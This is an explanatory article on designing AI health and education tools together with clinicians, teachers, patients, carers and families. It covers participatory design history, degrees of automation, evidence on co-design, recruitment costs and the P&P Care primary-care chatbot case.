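# Designing AI health and education tools with clinicians, teachers, carers and families

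## What human-centred design means, and how it differs from human review

Human-centred design means designing a system around the needs, tasks and setting of the people it affects, and testing it with them repeatedly. In health and education, this means that nurses, therapists, teachers, patients, pupils and their families help decide what an AI tool should do. Human review means that a person checks the tool's output and can change or stop it before it takes effect, which engineers often call having a "human in the loop". Design takes place before and between releases, while review takes place every time the tool runs. A project can include one without the other. For example, a company can write a diagnostic program without speaking to any nurses and still require a doctor to sign off each result, while a clinic can spend a year building a chatbot with its patients and then have no one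 check its replies.

In this field, a professional is the clinician, therapist, teacher or tutor responsible for the patient or learner. A carer ("caregiver" in American writing) is a person, usually unpaid and often a relative, who looks after a patient or someone with a disability.

### From the union hall to an ISO standard

Participatory design began with Scandinavian trade unions. In the early 1970s, the Norwegian Iron and Metalworkers Union worked with computer specialists so that its members could influence the systems being introduced in their workplaces (Kuhn and Winograd, *Participatory Design*, 1996). The union and one of those specialists, Kristen Nygaard, went on to create a national agreement that gave unions a right to take part in decisions about the design and introduction of new technology at work. Bauhaus Dessau dates the Norwegian project to 1971–73 and its Swedish successor,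 DEMOS, to 1975–79.

One DEMOS case shows why the unions got involved. Management at a locomotive repair shop was introducing a computer-based planning system, and workers at first objected to the minutes it allowed for each task. After studying the system with the researchers, they decided the main problem was its assumptions that their work could be done without skill and that only management should plan it. The union then ran its own investigation of production planning, found serious problems in how the shop organised materials and jobs, and used the findings in bargaining. A questionnaire about the planning screens would probably have missed both the assumptions and the problems with production planning.

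UTOPIA, a project begun in 1980 by Swedish and Danish researchers and the Nordic Graphic Workers Union, set out to build tools for laying out newspaper pages. Interviews produced poor specifications because much of a craft, such as knowing when a page "looks right", is hard to describe. The project made progress when designers and graphic workers visited plants together and acted out a day's work with mock-ups, which are cheap models that look like the equipment but do nothing.

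Software companies later adopted many of these techniques without the labour agreements behind them. Their usual method, user-centred design, brings in end users to find out what they need and to assess the resulting designs. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the approach as a standard, first as ISO 13407 and now as ISO 9241-210. The current edition, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), defines human-centred design as an approach that "aims to make interactive systems more usable" by focusing on how people use them and by applying ergonomics. ISO reviewed the standard in 2025 and left it in force.

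According to a note to the definition, the standard uses "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" because it also covers effects on people whom designers would not normally count as users. This matters in care, where the daughter of a man with dementia may live with the results of a tool she never uses. The standard also calls for involving users throughout design and development, but does not give them a vote. Its definition is about usability, and the text does not cover health or safety in detail, so a team can follow it faithfully without establishing whether the tool is safe for patients.

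### Consulting people and deciding with them

In co-design, the people affected by a tool make decisions about it together with the developers, whereas in consultation they give views that the developers are free to ignore. Felts, in *Using co-design to learn about family caregivers*, gives the example of a new park, where a co-designer involves the neighbourhood's residents in the planning. Asking the same residents to rank three finished plans would be consultation.

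In 1994 Tom Erickson of Apple proposed four measures of participation, which Kuhn and Winograd list: how directly people deal with the designers, how long they stay involved, how much of the system they can discuss, and how much control they have over decisions. Control separates co-design from consultation, and AI projects leave it out most often. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) placed 80 published AI projects on a scale from consulting people, through including them and collaborating with them, to letting them own the process. All 80 took input on the user interface. Only eight let participants influence the model, for instance its inputs or the threshold for raising a flag, and only eight involved them in settling the system's scope and purpose. Participants could not decide against using AI in any of the 80. Of the 68 projects that gathered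 preferences through methods such as interviews, surveys and role-play, 57 met their participants only once. The researchers on these projects advertised their participatory methods, so ordinary product development probably involves people less.

Readers therefore learn little from the label. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) defines co-design as collective creativity across the entire design process, yet the project it describes started from an existing prototype, a tool for predicting type 2 diabetes, which the group assessed and commented on. Felts and colleagues at the MIT AgeLab asked six groups of family carers and older adults to invent AI tools for caregiving. The researchers did not plan to build the tools, but used them as evidence of what the participants wanted. Felts acknowledges that because the exercise requires a solution that uses AI, people have little room to say they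 would like a different solution, or none.

### Who shapes the tool, and who acts when it runs

These two questions are separate, and much confusion comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to both. Four tools show how the answers combine.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. The team designed it with patients, carers, nurses, doctors and administrators. It did as well without staff at the patient's side as with them, although a specialist still saw every patient afterwards. LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, is nearly the reverse. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a school trial in which a human tutor mediated between the model and the pupil. The diabetes predictor had outside participants and produces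 an estimate for somebody else to act on. A general-purpose chatbot that a student uses alone has neither a local designer nor a supervisor.

| | A professional decides or approves | The tool acts on the patient or learner directly |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers shape the tool themselves** | LearnLM, with a tutor answering for each message | A general-purpose chatbot that a student uses alone |
| **Developers shape it with the people affected** | The diabetes predictor, which leaves treatment to others | PreA, interviewing patients without staff help |

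The rows differ by degree, since hardly any developer asks nobody anything. The columns hide some gradations too.

### Four degrees of automation

At the lowest degree, the AI is an assistive tool that gives advice, which a professional reads before deciding and acting. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial of this arrangement in 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers (licensed clinicians who are not doctors) led every consultation, with or without a language model's support.

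At the next level, the AI drafts and a person approves. In the LearnLM trial, 17 tutors supervised the model's exchanges with pupils and took ultimate responsibility for each one. This arrangement depends on careful checking, but people who approve machine output all day are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept it without enough scrutiny.

At the next level, the AI acts by itself and passes hard cases to a person. Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic aims to do this for repeat prescriptions. The software may renew medicines a clinician has already prescribed, but may not start new ones or handle controlled drugs. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a design in which doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewals go out, and the next 1,000 after they go out. The system then works by itself and calls a clinician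 when its own rules require one.

At the highest degree, the AI acts alone, with no rule for passing a case to a person. Some of the AI tutors that Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) studied in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* come close to this, helping students on evenings and weekends when no teaching assistant is available. Full automation means that no professional approves or delivers the individual action, so it includes both this degree and the cases that a system like Doctronic's would complete without referral.

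A tool's place on this ladder can change. About three months into the Utah pilot, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, so software meant for the third degree was running at the second. In early data reported by TechTarget, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, but doctors were also reviewing the 72%. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. For example, a very capable system has little autonomy if it must ask before each step.

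Other scales use terms that can mislead. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment from a distance. Feng and colleagues use five levels, named after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The American Medical Association, which maintains the codes that US doctors use for billing, sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous in *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026. There "autonomous" refers to who interprets the data, so it includes a Level I at which the software only makes a recommendation that a physician must accept or reject. On the ladder above, the same product only advises. The software starts treatment by itself only at Level III, where the treatment continues unless a clinician steps in.

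### Models and trials in plain words

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, hold a conversation or write a summary. Developers adapt one to a job in two main ways. Prompting means giving the model written instructions, which leave the model itself unchanged. One instructor in the 19-university trial told a chatbot to question students Socratically and not to give long answers. Another rewrote a prompt several times, but the model still gave the answers away. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, which changes the numbers inside the model that determine its replies. The choice matters for co-design because participants' decisions can be written into a prompt or a set of rules, whereas fine-tuning on records of past conversations copies existing habits,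 including bad ones.

In a randomised trial, Li and colleagues sorted university classes by subject and level, then randomly chose which would introduce their instructors' AI designs immediately and which would wait a term. Keen instructors and strong students should then be spread about equally between the two groups, so it is reasonable to attribute a difference in results to the tool.

They reported the gain as a standard deviation (SD) effect, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the usual spread of scores. This lets researchers compare results across different tests. The student-level figure was 0.32 SD. If exam marks typically spread by ten points, that is about three points, enough to lift a student from the middle of the class to roughly the 63rd percentile. For comparison, Li and colleagues cite a median of 0.10 SD for school programmes tested in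 randomised trials.

Any such figure is an estimate, and the confidence interval around it gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Researchers calculate a 95% interval using a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. Here it ran from 0.06 to 0.59, so the trial is good evidence that the designs helped, but it gives only a rough idea of how much. A gain in a trial also does not guarantee adoption, which is continued use of a tool in ordinary work after the study or pilot ends. Li and colleagues followed few classes through a second or third round.

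### The case for involvement and the case against waiting

The strongest version of the case for human-centred design is that a tool built without the people who will use it will misunderstand their work, meet their resistance, and lack legitimacy in a clinic or classroom even if it is accurate. In *Imagining Better AI-Enabled Healthcare Futures*, Doherty, Kallina and colleagues (2024) write that the vast majority of digital clinical innovations fail outright or meet resistance from staff, mainly because they neglect clinicians' needs, values and ways of working. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026) adds the argument about legitimacy, citing work that treats involving patients, families and non-technical staff as a precondition for governing medical AI.

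The practical half of that claim can be tested, but the evidence for it is weaker than its confident wording suggests. Doherty and colleagues wrote a short position paper that draws on work by researchers who specialise in involving users. Many projects that neglected users failed, but that does not show how many would have failed even with users involved. There are also few projects that involved users carefully to compare them with. *Who Is in the Room?* mentions a review that screened 819 articles on AI, healthcare and value-sensitive design (a method that builds in the values of the people affected) and found nine that engaged with the method meaningfully. The moral half, that people should have a say in what governs their care, does not depend on trial results.

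One objection is that involvement takes time and money when the need is urgent. The researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed described funding that might not last and managers with other priorities, and one thought that full participation would mean people "literally coming to the office with me and making every decision with me". Meanwhile, many patients and learners have no professional to wait for, and for somebody with no doctor, the alternative to an AI may be no care at all. Fortune (2026) reported that Utah officials defended their pilot of AI prescription renewals by citing lower costs, fewer lapses in medication and some relief for overstretched rural clinicians, though physician groups warned of risks to patients. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also cites provider shortages and cost. Feng and colleagues add that human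 intervention can make the result worse when the material is too complex for the person to follow.

This argument is strong on who acts when the tool runs but much weaker on who shapes the tool. A patient without a doctor may gain from software that works unattended, but her lack of a doctor is no reason to design it without her, especially since she has the fewest people to turn to when it is wrong. The remaining complaint, about delay, depends on how long involvement takes, and one of Delgado's interviewees admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours.

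## Choosing whom to involve, and how early

What a project gains from the time it spends involving people depends mostly on whom it invites and when. Teams involve people to gain knowledge, encourage uptake and earn legitimacy, and each purpose calls for different people. A team that lacks knowledge should look for people with unusual experience, while one worried about uptake needs people whose colleagues will follow their lead. A team that owes people a say in the design needs representatives whom those people accept.

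### Knowledge that developers lack

To support the argument that participants' knowledge improves a tool, a project would have to show that they raised something the developers had missed, that the developers changed the tool in response, and that the change made it better. Most published projects show only the first of these.

Developers do miss things. *The ethical application of artificial intelligence in digital health* (Armstrong and Winter, 2026) gives the example of pulmonary hypertension, high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Hospitals can measure the disease in detail, but the measurements capture little of the fear, fatigue and lost independence that patients live with. The paper also cites a widely used US algorithm that treated the cost of a person's care as a sign of how ill that person was. Black patients' care often cost less than that of white patients with similar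 needs, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same risk score. Researchers found that error by analysing data, so it shows that developers can choose bad measures, but not that a workshop would have caught this one.

*Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design* (Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 11 people with heart failure helped design a tool that predicts cardiovascular risk. A European project is developing the tool to support doctors' decisions, such as whether someone in the emergency department can safely go home. The patients took an online course and attended a webinar on AI, then met for two days of facilitated sessions, which ended with them designing their ideal tool. At first they expected to react to something already made. Later, two groups working separately produced almost the same design, and both turned the clinicians'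 tool into one for patients.

Both groups wanted the tool to consider the whole person as well as the test results, and to describe risk in plain terms with next steps instead of a number. They also wanted it to withhold an answer when it could not give a reliable one, and to let patients choose how much to learn. Patients asked for emotional safeguards as well, because the prediction concerned their own risk of death. Some of these requests affect more than the interface. To withhold unreliable answers, the tool needs some way to estimate its own reliability, and considering the whole person may require data that an emergency department never collects.

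Eleven volunteers can show that a need exists but not how common it is. A random group of 11 heart-failure patients has about a 91% chance of including at least one person with a problem that affects one patient in five. The chance falls to 69% for a problem that affects one in ten, and to 20% for one in 50. People who will take a course and give up two days are probably healthier and keener than most patients, so the workshop's chances would be lower than these.

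The agreement between the groups is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because both had the same training and did activities based on the same trustworthy-AI principles, which already include explanation and reliability. Neither group included a doctor, and patients asked for their ideal tool will naturally design one for patients. The workshop gives good reason to reconsider whom the tool is for, and it produced a list of requirements to check with more people. It has not yet shown that the resulting tool is better, since the researchers still have to apply the designs in their project.

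Participants can also ask for something without seeing its drawbacks. Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)*, ran a two-day workshop with 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic or Latino people aged 18 to 24. Participants tried ChatGPT on worries such as burnout and parental pressure, then sketched chatbots they would prefer. ChatGPT had told one international student about the struggles of immigrants' children, which was a different situation. It had advised another participant to open up to a friend, as if everyone came from a culture where people talk easily about mental health. The group wanted chatbots to ask about a person's background instead of guessing.

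Developers from other backgrounds could easily miss that. Yet the participants rarely discussed what might happen to such personal details after they typed them in, and a company that built exactly what they asked for would hold more sensitive data about them. They also disagreed about what role a chatbot should have alongside formal mental health care. The knowledge argument therefore supports inviting users together with someone who understands privacy and clinical risk.

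### Whether people use what they helped to shape

Testing the claim that people use what they helped to shape would require comparing similar tools, some made with users and some without, and recording who was still using each one months later. The nearest evidence is discouraging. *Is Participatory Design Associated with the Effectiveness of Serious Digital Games* (DeSmet, Thompson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 61 randomised studies of 58 games that promote healthy living. Games that users had helped to design throughout improved behaviour by 0.075 SD, while games that users had only tested in a finished version improved it by 0.520 SD, with a wide interval of 0.150 to 0.890.

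Although the trials assigned players to games at random, design teams chose their own methods, so teams that chose participation may have differed in other ways. The searches also ended in 2014. Still, co-designed games did better when users had worked on the challenge and worse when they had worked on the characters or the game world, so users' time may be better spent on how a tool works than on how it looks.

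Later reviews give no more support. In *Digital Interventions Targeting Parents to Improve Early Childhood Movement, Nutrition, and Sleep*, a 2026 review, 16 of 24 tools with some co-design showed signs of working, as did 10 of 14 without it. The reviewers counted even pilot testing as co-design, which would make any difference harder to detect. *The effects of co-designed physical activity interventions in older adults* could pool only two studies. The estimated effect was 0.28 SD, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.69, so the true effect could be anything from a small loss to a large gain. *An umbrella review on how digital health intervention co-design is conducted* (Kilfoy, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) rated all 21 reviews it examined critically low in quality. Involvement can also cause problems. *Optimizing Participant Engagement in Cyberhealth Co-Design* (2025) reports that two earlier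 reviews found raised expectations among users and misunderstandings that led to conflict.

A sense of ownership can explain why the 11 people in a workshop might use a tool, but not why the hospital's other patients would, since they had no part in shaping it. The ownership argument is more plausible on a ward with 20 nurses or in a small school, where most of the eventual users can take part.

### A claim to a say

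People affected by a tool have a claim to a say in it. Jeon and colleagues express this in the words of the disability movement, "nothing about us without us". Showing that a project met this claim takes evidence about its process: which decisions were open, whether participants ever prevailed against the developers' preference, and whether they could speak for people who were absent.

It is fair not to give a workshop of 11 volunteers the final say on everything, because nobody elected them and regulators and hospital boards already answer for safety. But their lack of a mandate is a poor reason to leave patients out, and a team can partly address it by asking patient associations, school councils or unions to choose some of the participants.

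Some decisions may be outside the control of everyone taking part. *ONION* (2025), a paper on designing databases with communities, summarises work on a "participatory ceiling" in large AI models, where imbalances of power limit what participants can change. A hospital that rents a general-purpose model can give patients a say over its instructions, the local rules and whether to rent it at all, but not over how the supplier trained it. The hospital should tell patients this before they agree to take part.

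### What each group can and cannot contribute

Patients can describe symptoms between appointments and say when they want a person. Foresman, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, asked 17 patients and relatives to rate their comfort with five uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 5. Software that takes notes during a visit scored 4.24. An AI-generated human who tells a patient by video that she has diabetes, with no doctor present, scored 1.68. However, participants gave these ratings after one-minute descriptions, and patients cannot judge from a description whether the software is accurate. Similarly, a pupil knows which hint made her give up, but not whether she would have learned more without it.

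Carers often notice changes first, and they do much of the work a tool creates, such as managing devices and responding to alerts. However, they cannot report how breathlessness feels to the person they care for. Other family members may give no care but still matter to the design, because they share the tablet, pay for the phone or worry from another city. They know the household but have a weaker claim to decide about treatment.

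Desai, Dobes and colleagues (2026), in *Patient- and Caregiver-Informed Considerations for the Design and Implementation of Generative AI*, brought both groups into work on clinical decision support, meaning software that supplies information for a medical decision. They held six discussions with 16 advocates: ten for patients, five for carers and one for both. The first seven people produced a list of considerations, which a fresh nine then rated and revised. The final list covers:

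- standards and design principles
- co-design with end users
- mistrust of the health system
- monitoring for accuracy
- education and training
- support for clinicians' work and their relationship with patients
- use of all of a patient's data to tailor the output

The first version asked only that hospitals consult patients and give them choices, and co-design replaced that item. Participants also warned that patients would have to give the same information twice if the clinician never read what the software collected. Advocates recruited through existing networks are good at spotting such problems, but they probably know the system better than a newly diagnosed patient does.

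Front-line professionals know the exceptions, the shortcuts and the tasks that nobody wrote down, but they see little of what happens at home. This group should be broad. *Co-design with affect stories and applied ethics for health technologies* (2024) lists receptionists and cleaners among those who should take part where relevant, and a receptionist will know who phones when an online system fails. Managers can promise money and staff, including a nurse to read the alerts at weekends, but they are less reliable on how people do the work, as the planners at the Swedish locomotive repair shop showed.

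Projects tend to choose more narrowly than this. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, studied 37 AI projects and found that most recruited either the system's end users or people who created and labelled its data. Some left patients out of tools for health workers, partly because patients were hard to engage and had a less direct connection to the system. The heart-failure workshop shows why that reasoning is circular. If a team defines the clinician as the user, it will invite clinicians, and then nobody present is likely to suggest that the user should be the patient.

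### Where interests conflict

Patients, families and professionals sometimes want the same thing. In *Content and design considerations for digital supportive care tools for patients*, Zanni, Rebillon and colleagues (2026) interviewed French cancer patients, relatives and professionals. All three groups broadly wanted an optional source of information that kept human contact. People agree easily about a tool that is hypothetical and optional, but conflict starts once someone has to give up time, control or privacy.

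Foresman's participants liked the note-taking software very much, but one wanted to review the notes before they entered the record. That is a reasonable safeguard for the patient, though it brings back some of the paperwork the software was supposed to remove for the doctor. A patient may also choose not to see her risk of death, even though the doctor needs to know it when deciding whether to send her home. Meetings that include both patients and doctors do not settle such differences fairly by themselves. Kilfoy and colleagues list power imbalances, groupthink and the favouring of professionals' opinions over patients' among the barriers to co-design.

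Parents and children can disagree about whether a tool should be private. In Jeon's workshop, one team's scenario was about a young adult asking ChatGPT how to come out to their family. A parent might want alerts about conversations like that, but a child who knew about the alerts might stop using the tool or secretly use another. Parents also have good reason to want to hear about danger. Developers should ask parents and children separately, agree on the few events that would trigger a call home, and tell the child about them in advance.

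Employers and staff may both welcome software that saves an hour a day but disagree about how to use the time. Nurses may want to spend it with patients, while the hospital may want to add appointments. Software that records how often nurses overrule it also gives managers a new way to judge them. Staff may not raise these concerns in front of their line manager, so they need a separate meeting or a union representative.

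Before disagreements arise, the team should write down who will make each final decision. For instance, the patient could decide which relatives see her messages, a senior clinician could set the threshold for alerts, and managers and staff representatives could agree on limits to the use of performance data.

### Involving people before the outcome is fixed

Developers of a predictive model choose what it should predict, decide which categories of information to use, gather data in those categories and then train it. Each step limits the next. A workshop on the wording of the cost-based algorithm's risk score could not have helped the patients the algorithm overlooked. Someone asked earlier, before "need" had been defined, might have pointed out that people who struggle to get care cost very little.

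Donia and Shaw (2021), in *Co-design and Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Health*, add a difficulty peculiar to machine learning. The systems change over time, so it is hard to see how anyone's input affected the result. Armstrong and Winter build on their work to argue that co-design must come before outcomes, categories and deployment goals are fixed. After that, participants can only choose between versions of a system whose aims were set without them.

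It is unclear how often participants help define the problem an AI project is meant to solve. *Voices in the Loop* (2026) maps 131 participatory AI projects, of which 85 documented participation in formulating the problem and only 24 in design. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) gives nearly the opposite picture, in which experts usually define the problem on their own, as they did in most of the projects that Delgado and colleagues studied. The map is a poor guide to ordinary product development because it includes 39 community-led projects and 22 on governance, where people would naturally start with the problem. In heart failure care, *Co-constructing stories with patients with heart failure to envision future remote care* (Nieuwenhuys, van Iterson and colleagues, 2026) notes that hospitals often involve patients only after remote-monitoring systems are in place.

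Involving patients soon after a project starts can still be late, because its aims may already be set. AI4HF, another European heart-failure project, began in June 2023 and met 14 patients from five countries that September, according to the European Heart Network's *First AI4HF workshop with EHN patient consultants held in Brussels* (2023). The European Society of Cardiology reports that the project had engaged more than 200 people within two years. By the first meeting, however, it already had a plan to predict patients' risk from a very large dataset and give them personalised advice. For a grant-funded project, involving people "before the outcome is fixed" means involving them before the application goes in, when there is usually no money to pay them.

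Early participation can save money later. *Participatory AI* (2025) describes Wikinsert, a project whose participants rejected automation before the team had built it. But people find it hard to discuss a tool that does not exist, and a trained model gives them nothing visible to react to. A sensible compromise is to meet once about the problem, before anyone chooses data, and again when there is a rough version to try.

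### Carers and others whom recruiters miss

Armstrong and Winter write that digital health projects include carers inconsistently, and two reviews support this. *Co-created Technological Solutions for Caregivers in Health Care*, a 2023 review of technology for carers, found that very few studies had included carers in co-design. In *Family caregivers' experiences of involvement in co-design research*, Samuelsson, Skov and colleagues (2026) screened 10,189 records for studies of carers' own views on taking part. They kept 18 studies covering 210 carers, and six of the studies were in dementia. These figures somewhat understate involvement, because they excluded studies that combined carers' answers with other people's. They still concluded that carers are under-represented and asked researchers to reach those with the heaviest duties, who probably also have the most to gain from a good tool.

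Poor reporting hides other gaps in who takes part. Only one of the 21 reviews that Kilfoy and colleagues examined gave participants' race or ethnicity. Kilfoy and colleagues also describe "super-users", who volunteer for many projects and may not resemble the patients a tool is meant for. Foresman and colleagues wanted a diverse group, yet 11 of their 17 participants had postgraduate degrees. Of the 36 cancer patients whose interviews Zanni and colleagues analysed, 31 were women and 31 had studied beyond high school.

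Very young children cannot weigh up whether to share their data, but they can reject a design by losing interest, getting upset or using it for something else. A team can watch them use a rough prototype and ask parents and teachers to interpret the children's reactions. A parent's signature permits the session, but a child can still refuse by turning away.

Researchers often exclude people with dementia at the outset, as Zanni and colleagues did with anyone who had a current or past cognitive disorder. Most studies in *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* (2023), which covered people with dementia and their carers, gave no details of how researchers had adapted the technology. Only two included an account of how developers made it, and in both the developers worked with groups that included people with dementia and carers, so involving them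 is possible. Short visits at home with a working phone or tablet will usually suit them better than a day-long workshop with sticky notes.

Carers can struggle with the format too. During one session in *Co-Design to Support the Development of Inclusive eHealth Tools for Caregivers* (2020), a researcher asked a woman what she thought of a website. She said that the shower at home was downstairs, where her husband could not use it, and that she had bought armrests for the toilet. The researchers decided that she mainly needed to talk, and listened. A facilitator could also have recorded what she said about her house as a requirement.

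One line in a recruitment notice can exclude minority-language speakers. Foresman and colleagues accepted only English speakers, and Zanni and colleagues required fluent French. Parker, Vardoulakis and colleagues, in *Participatory AI Considerations for Advancing Racial Health Equity*, describe a wider pattern in which health AI is developed largely without racially minoritised communities. An interpreter at an English-language meeting helps, but a separate group in the participants' own language lets them argue with one another. Kilfoy and colleagues mention a project with Māori and Pacific Islander communities that used cultural advisers and had elders open and close the sessions.

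Payment affects who can take part. Desai and colleagues offered $50 for a discussion of about an hour, and Foresman and colleagues paid $100 for two hours. Jeon and colleagues paid $180 for two days, which is much less per hour. A carer who cannot leave her husband alone also needs somebody to sit with him, so the budget has to cover that as well as her fee.

### A recruitment plan for one tool

Suppose a US hospital is considering software that texts people after treatment for heart failure, reminds them about medicines, asks about symptoms and passes worrying replies to a nurse. The hospital invites 12 patients, eight carers, six front-line staff (three nurses, a doctor, a pharmacist and a receptionist) and two managers. Four of the patients speak mainly Spanish, three have memory problems and three rarely use a smartphone. These groups can overlap. At least four of the carers provide care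 every day.

Jeon and colleagues found 29 interested people for 13 places. At that rate the hospital needs about 45 interested people to fill the 20 places for patients and carers. It takes no more than five people from its existing patient panel and finds the rest through discharge nurses, rehabilitation classes, a carers' charity and Spanish-speaking community groups. It also records who declined and why.

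Patients, carers and front-line staff each give eight hours: a two-hour meeting about the problem, two hours of preparation by phone or at home, and two design sessions of two hours each. Managers attend the first and last sessions during working hours. Patients and carers meet separately from staff until the final session. The $50 hourly fee is what Foresman and colleagues paid, and the other rates are assumptions to replace with local prices.

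| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' fees | 12 people × 8 hours × $50 | $4,800 |
| Carers' fees | 8 people × 8 hours × $50 | $3,200 |
| Replacement care, including travel time | 8 carers × 12 hours × $30 | $2,880 |
| Cover for front-line staff | 6 people × 8 hours × $60 | $2,880 |
| Spanish-speaking facilitator and interpreter | 16 hours × $75 | $1,200 |
| Translated and easy-to-read materials | Fixed sum | $800 |
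| Travel | 20 people × 3 trips × $25 | $1,500 |
| Payments to community groups | 4 groups × $500 | $2,000 |
| Coordinator | 120 hours × $45 | $5,400 |
| Reserve | 10% of the above | $2,466 |
| **Total** | | **$27,126** |

Twelve patients are enough to find common problems. If the four Spanish speakers were chosen at random, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them had a difficulty shared by half of Spanish-speaking patients, but only a 34% chance if the difficulty affected a tenth of them. A short questionnaire to a few hundred recently discharged patients would cost extra, but it would show how common each problem is.

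The first meeting takes place before the hospital chooses a supplier, and its agenda includes whether to have the software at all. If patients would rather have a weekly call from a nurse, the hospital learns this after paying patients and carers $2,000 in fees, but before signing a contract.

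## Running design sessions and turning them into a working system

After recruiting participants, the team has to turn what they say into changes in the software. Few projects have published this work in enough detail to follow from start to finish. One of the few papers that does, *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes P&P Care, a chatbot for Chinese communities that are short of doctors, from the first workshop to a large trial. The chatbot asks about symptoms, medical history, living conditions and mood. It then offers one to three possible diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each, and suggests tests to ask for. No professional takes part in the conversation, although the researchers told trial participants not to manage a disease on the chatbot's advice without a clinician.

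### How P&P Care took shape

The project had a community track of patients, carers and community health workers, and a research track of doctors, public health specialists and engineers. In each phase, the two groups swapped roles for part of the time. Engineers played patients with little education who struggled to describe their symptoms, and community members played researchers who had to name the problems and decide what would count as success. The team hoped this would keep the experts from dominating.

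The first phase, "contextual understanding", took place in Beijing in September and October 2024. Twelve patients, eight carers, 16 health workers and eight researchers together tried three health chatbots already on the Chinese market. People did not know how to start a conversation, correct the chatbot's mistakes, steer it or control how long it went on. *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them* describes an older woman who worried less about getting a wrong answer than about not knowing how to begin. Residents also politely told the research team that the existing tools were of no use to them. The team took this as a reason to build a better chatbot rather than abandon the idea.

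In the second phase, "cocreation", the team built a prototype and a set of lessons to go with it. The older woman's fear led to a short video on how to open a conversation. Participants wanted lessons in small pieces, so each video lasts 30 seconds or less. They voted on the content, and 34 of the 36 preferred picking lessons in any order to following a fixed sequence.

In the third phase, "testing and refinement", residents took the role of researchers and said what they would value in a health chatbot. Two of the scoring criteria came from their answers: whether the conversation lasts about as long as the person expects, and whether it is clear and brief. The chatbot then talked to simulated patients and reached the target of 3.5 out of 5 on every measure except health awareness, which is how well patients understand their own health needs. The team concluded that the chatbot needed to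 be used alongside the lessons.

The last phase, "implementation and evolution", tested the chatbot with new people. In a Beijing pilot, 12 of 20 patients preferred speaking to typing. The demand came from older people and those who read with difficulty, so the engineers added live speech-to-text. In a second pilot, with 50 patients in ten other provinces, only four of ten people in the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing finished their conversation because the connection kept failing. The engineers rebuilt the network handling so that the chatbot sends text first, shortens messages when the connection is slow, stores some material on the phone and waits longer before timing out. Completion then reached 98.43% in a simulation of a very bad network. Better evidence comes from the later trial, in which only 31 of 2,202 people left because of network trouble.

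The connection problem emerged in early 2025, months after the first workshop. All the early sessions had taken place in Beijing, where nobody would have thought to raise it. Role-play did not reveal it either, because an engineer pretending to be a villager will notice medical jargon but is still using the office network.

### What the trial tested

In March 2025 the team recruited adults in 11 provinces and analysed results for 2,113 of them, 59% from rural areas. Everyone recalled recent symptoms and then talked to the chatbot. A random half also received the video lessons beforehand. Assessors who did not know each person's group read the conversations and scored health awareness. The average score was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without, a difference of about 0.54 SD.

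Both groups used the same co-designed chatbot, so the trial tested the lessons. It gives good evidence that the lessons helped people hold a more informative conversation, but it cannot show that the chatbot was better than one built without residents. PreA, the chatbot that interviews patients before a specialist visit, provides better evidence on that question.

Even the result for the lessons needs some care. The assessors came from the panel whose scores the team had used to improve the lessons, so the lessons may partly have taught people to do what the panel rewards. Participants' own ratings of their awareness hardly differed (3.79 against 3.72, which could be chance). Rural residents, the people the team had most wanted to build the tool for, gained 0.53 points, while urban residents gained 0.73.

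A comparison with ordinary care would have been more useful, but the team could not arrange a group that received it. There were too few doctors, and those available did not want researchers recording their routine work because of privacy and the extra load. Instead, after the trial, the team collected 110 conversations from clinics and 110 from a telemedicine site. P&P Care scored higher on diagnosis, at 4.13 against 2.86 and 2.30. But patients were not randomly assigned to these groups, and scores based on transcripts give doctors little credit for physical examinations, such as listening to the chest. Doctors examined the patient in 39% of the clinic cases.

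### Why AI is harder to co-design

Mock-ups were enough for the graphic workers in the UTOPIA project, but a chatbot's value lies in its replies, which a cardboard mock-up cannot give. People who have never used such a system ask for too little, because they do not know what it can do, or for too much. Professionals have the same trouble. *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "gulf of envisionment" for a team's difficulty in knowing what to ask of an AI before seeing its output.

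A chatbot's behaviour also varies from one reply to the next. In *Roleplay-doh*, Louie, Nandi and colleagues (2024) let experienced counsellors write rules for an AI patient that trainees could practise on. In early tests, 55 of 276 replies from GPT-4 broke the counsellors' rules or sounded wrong in the conversation. Newer models follow instructions better, but workshop participants can still miss faults. If a chatbot goes wrong in one reply out of five, a participant who gets five replies has about a one-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong.

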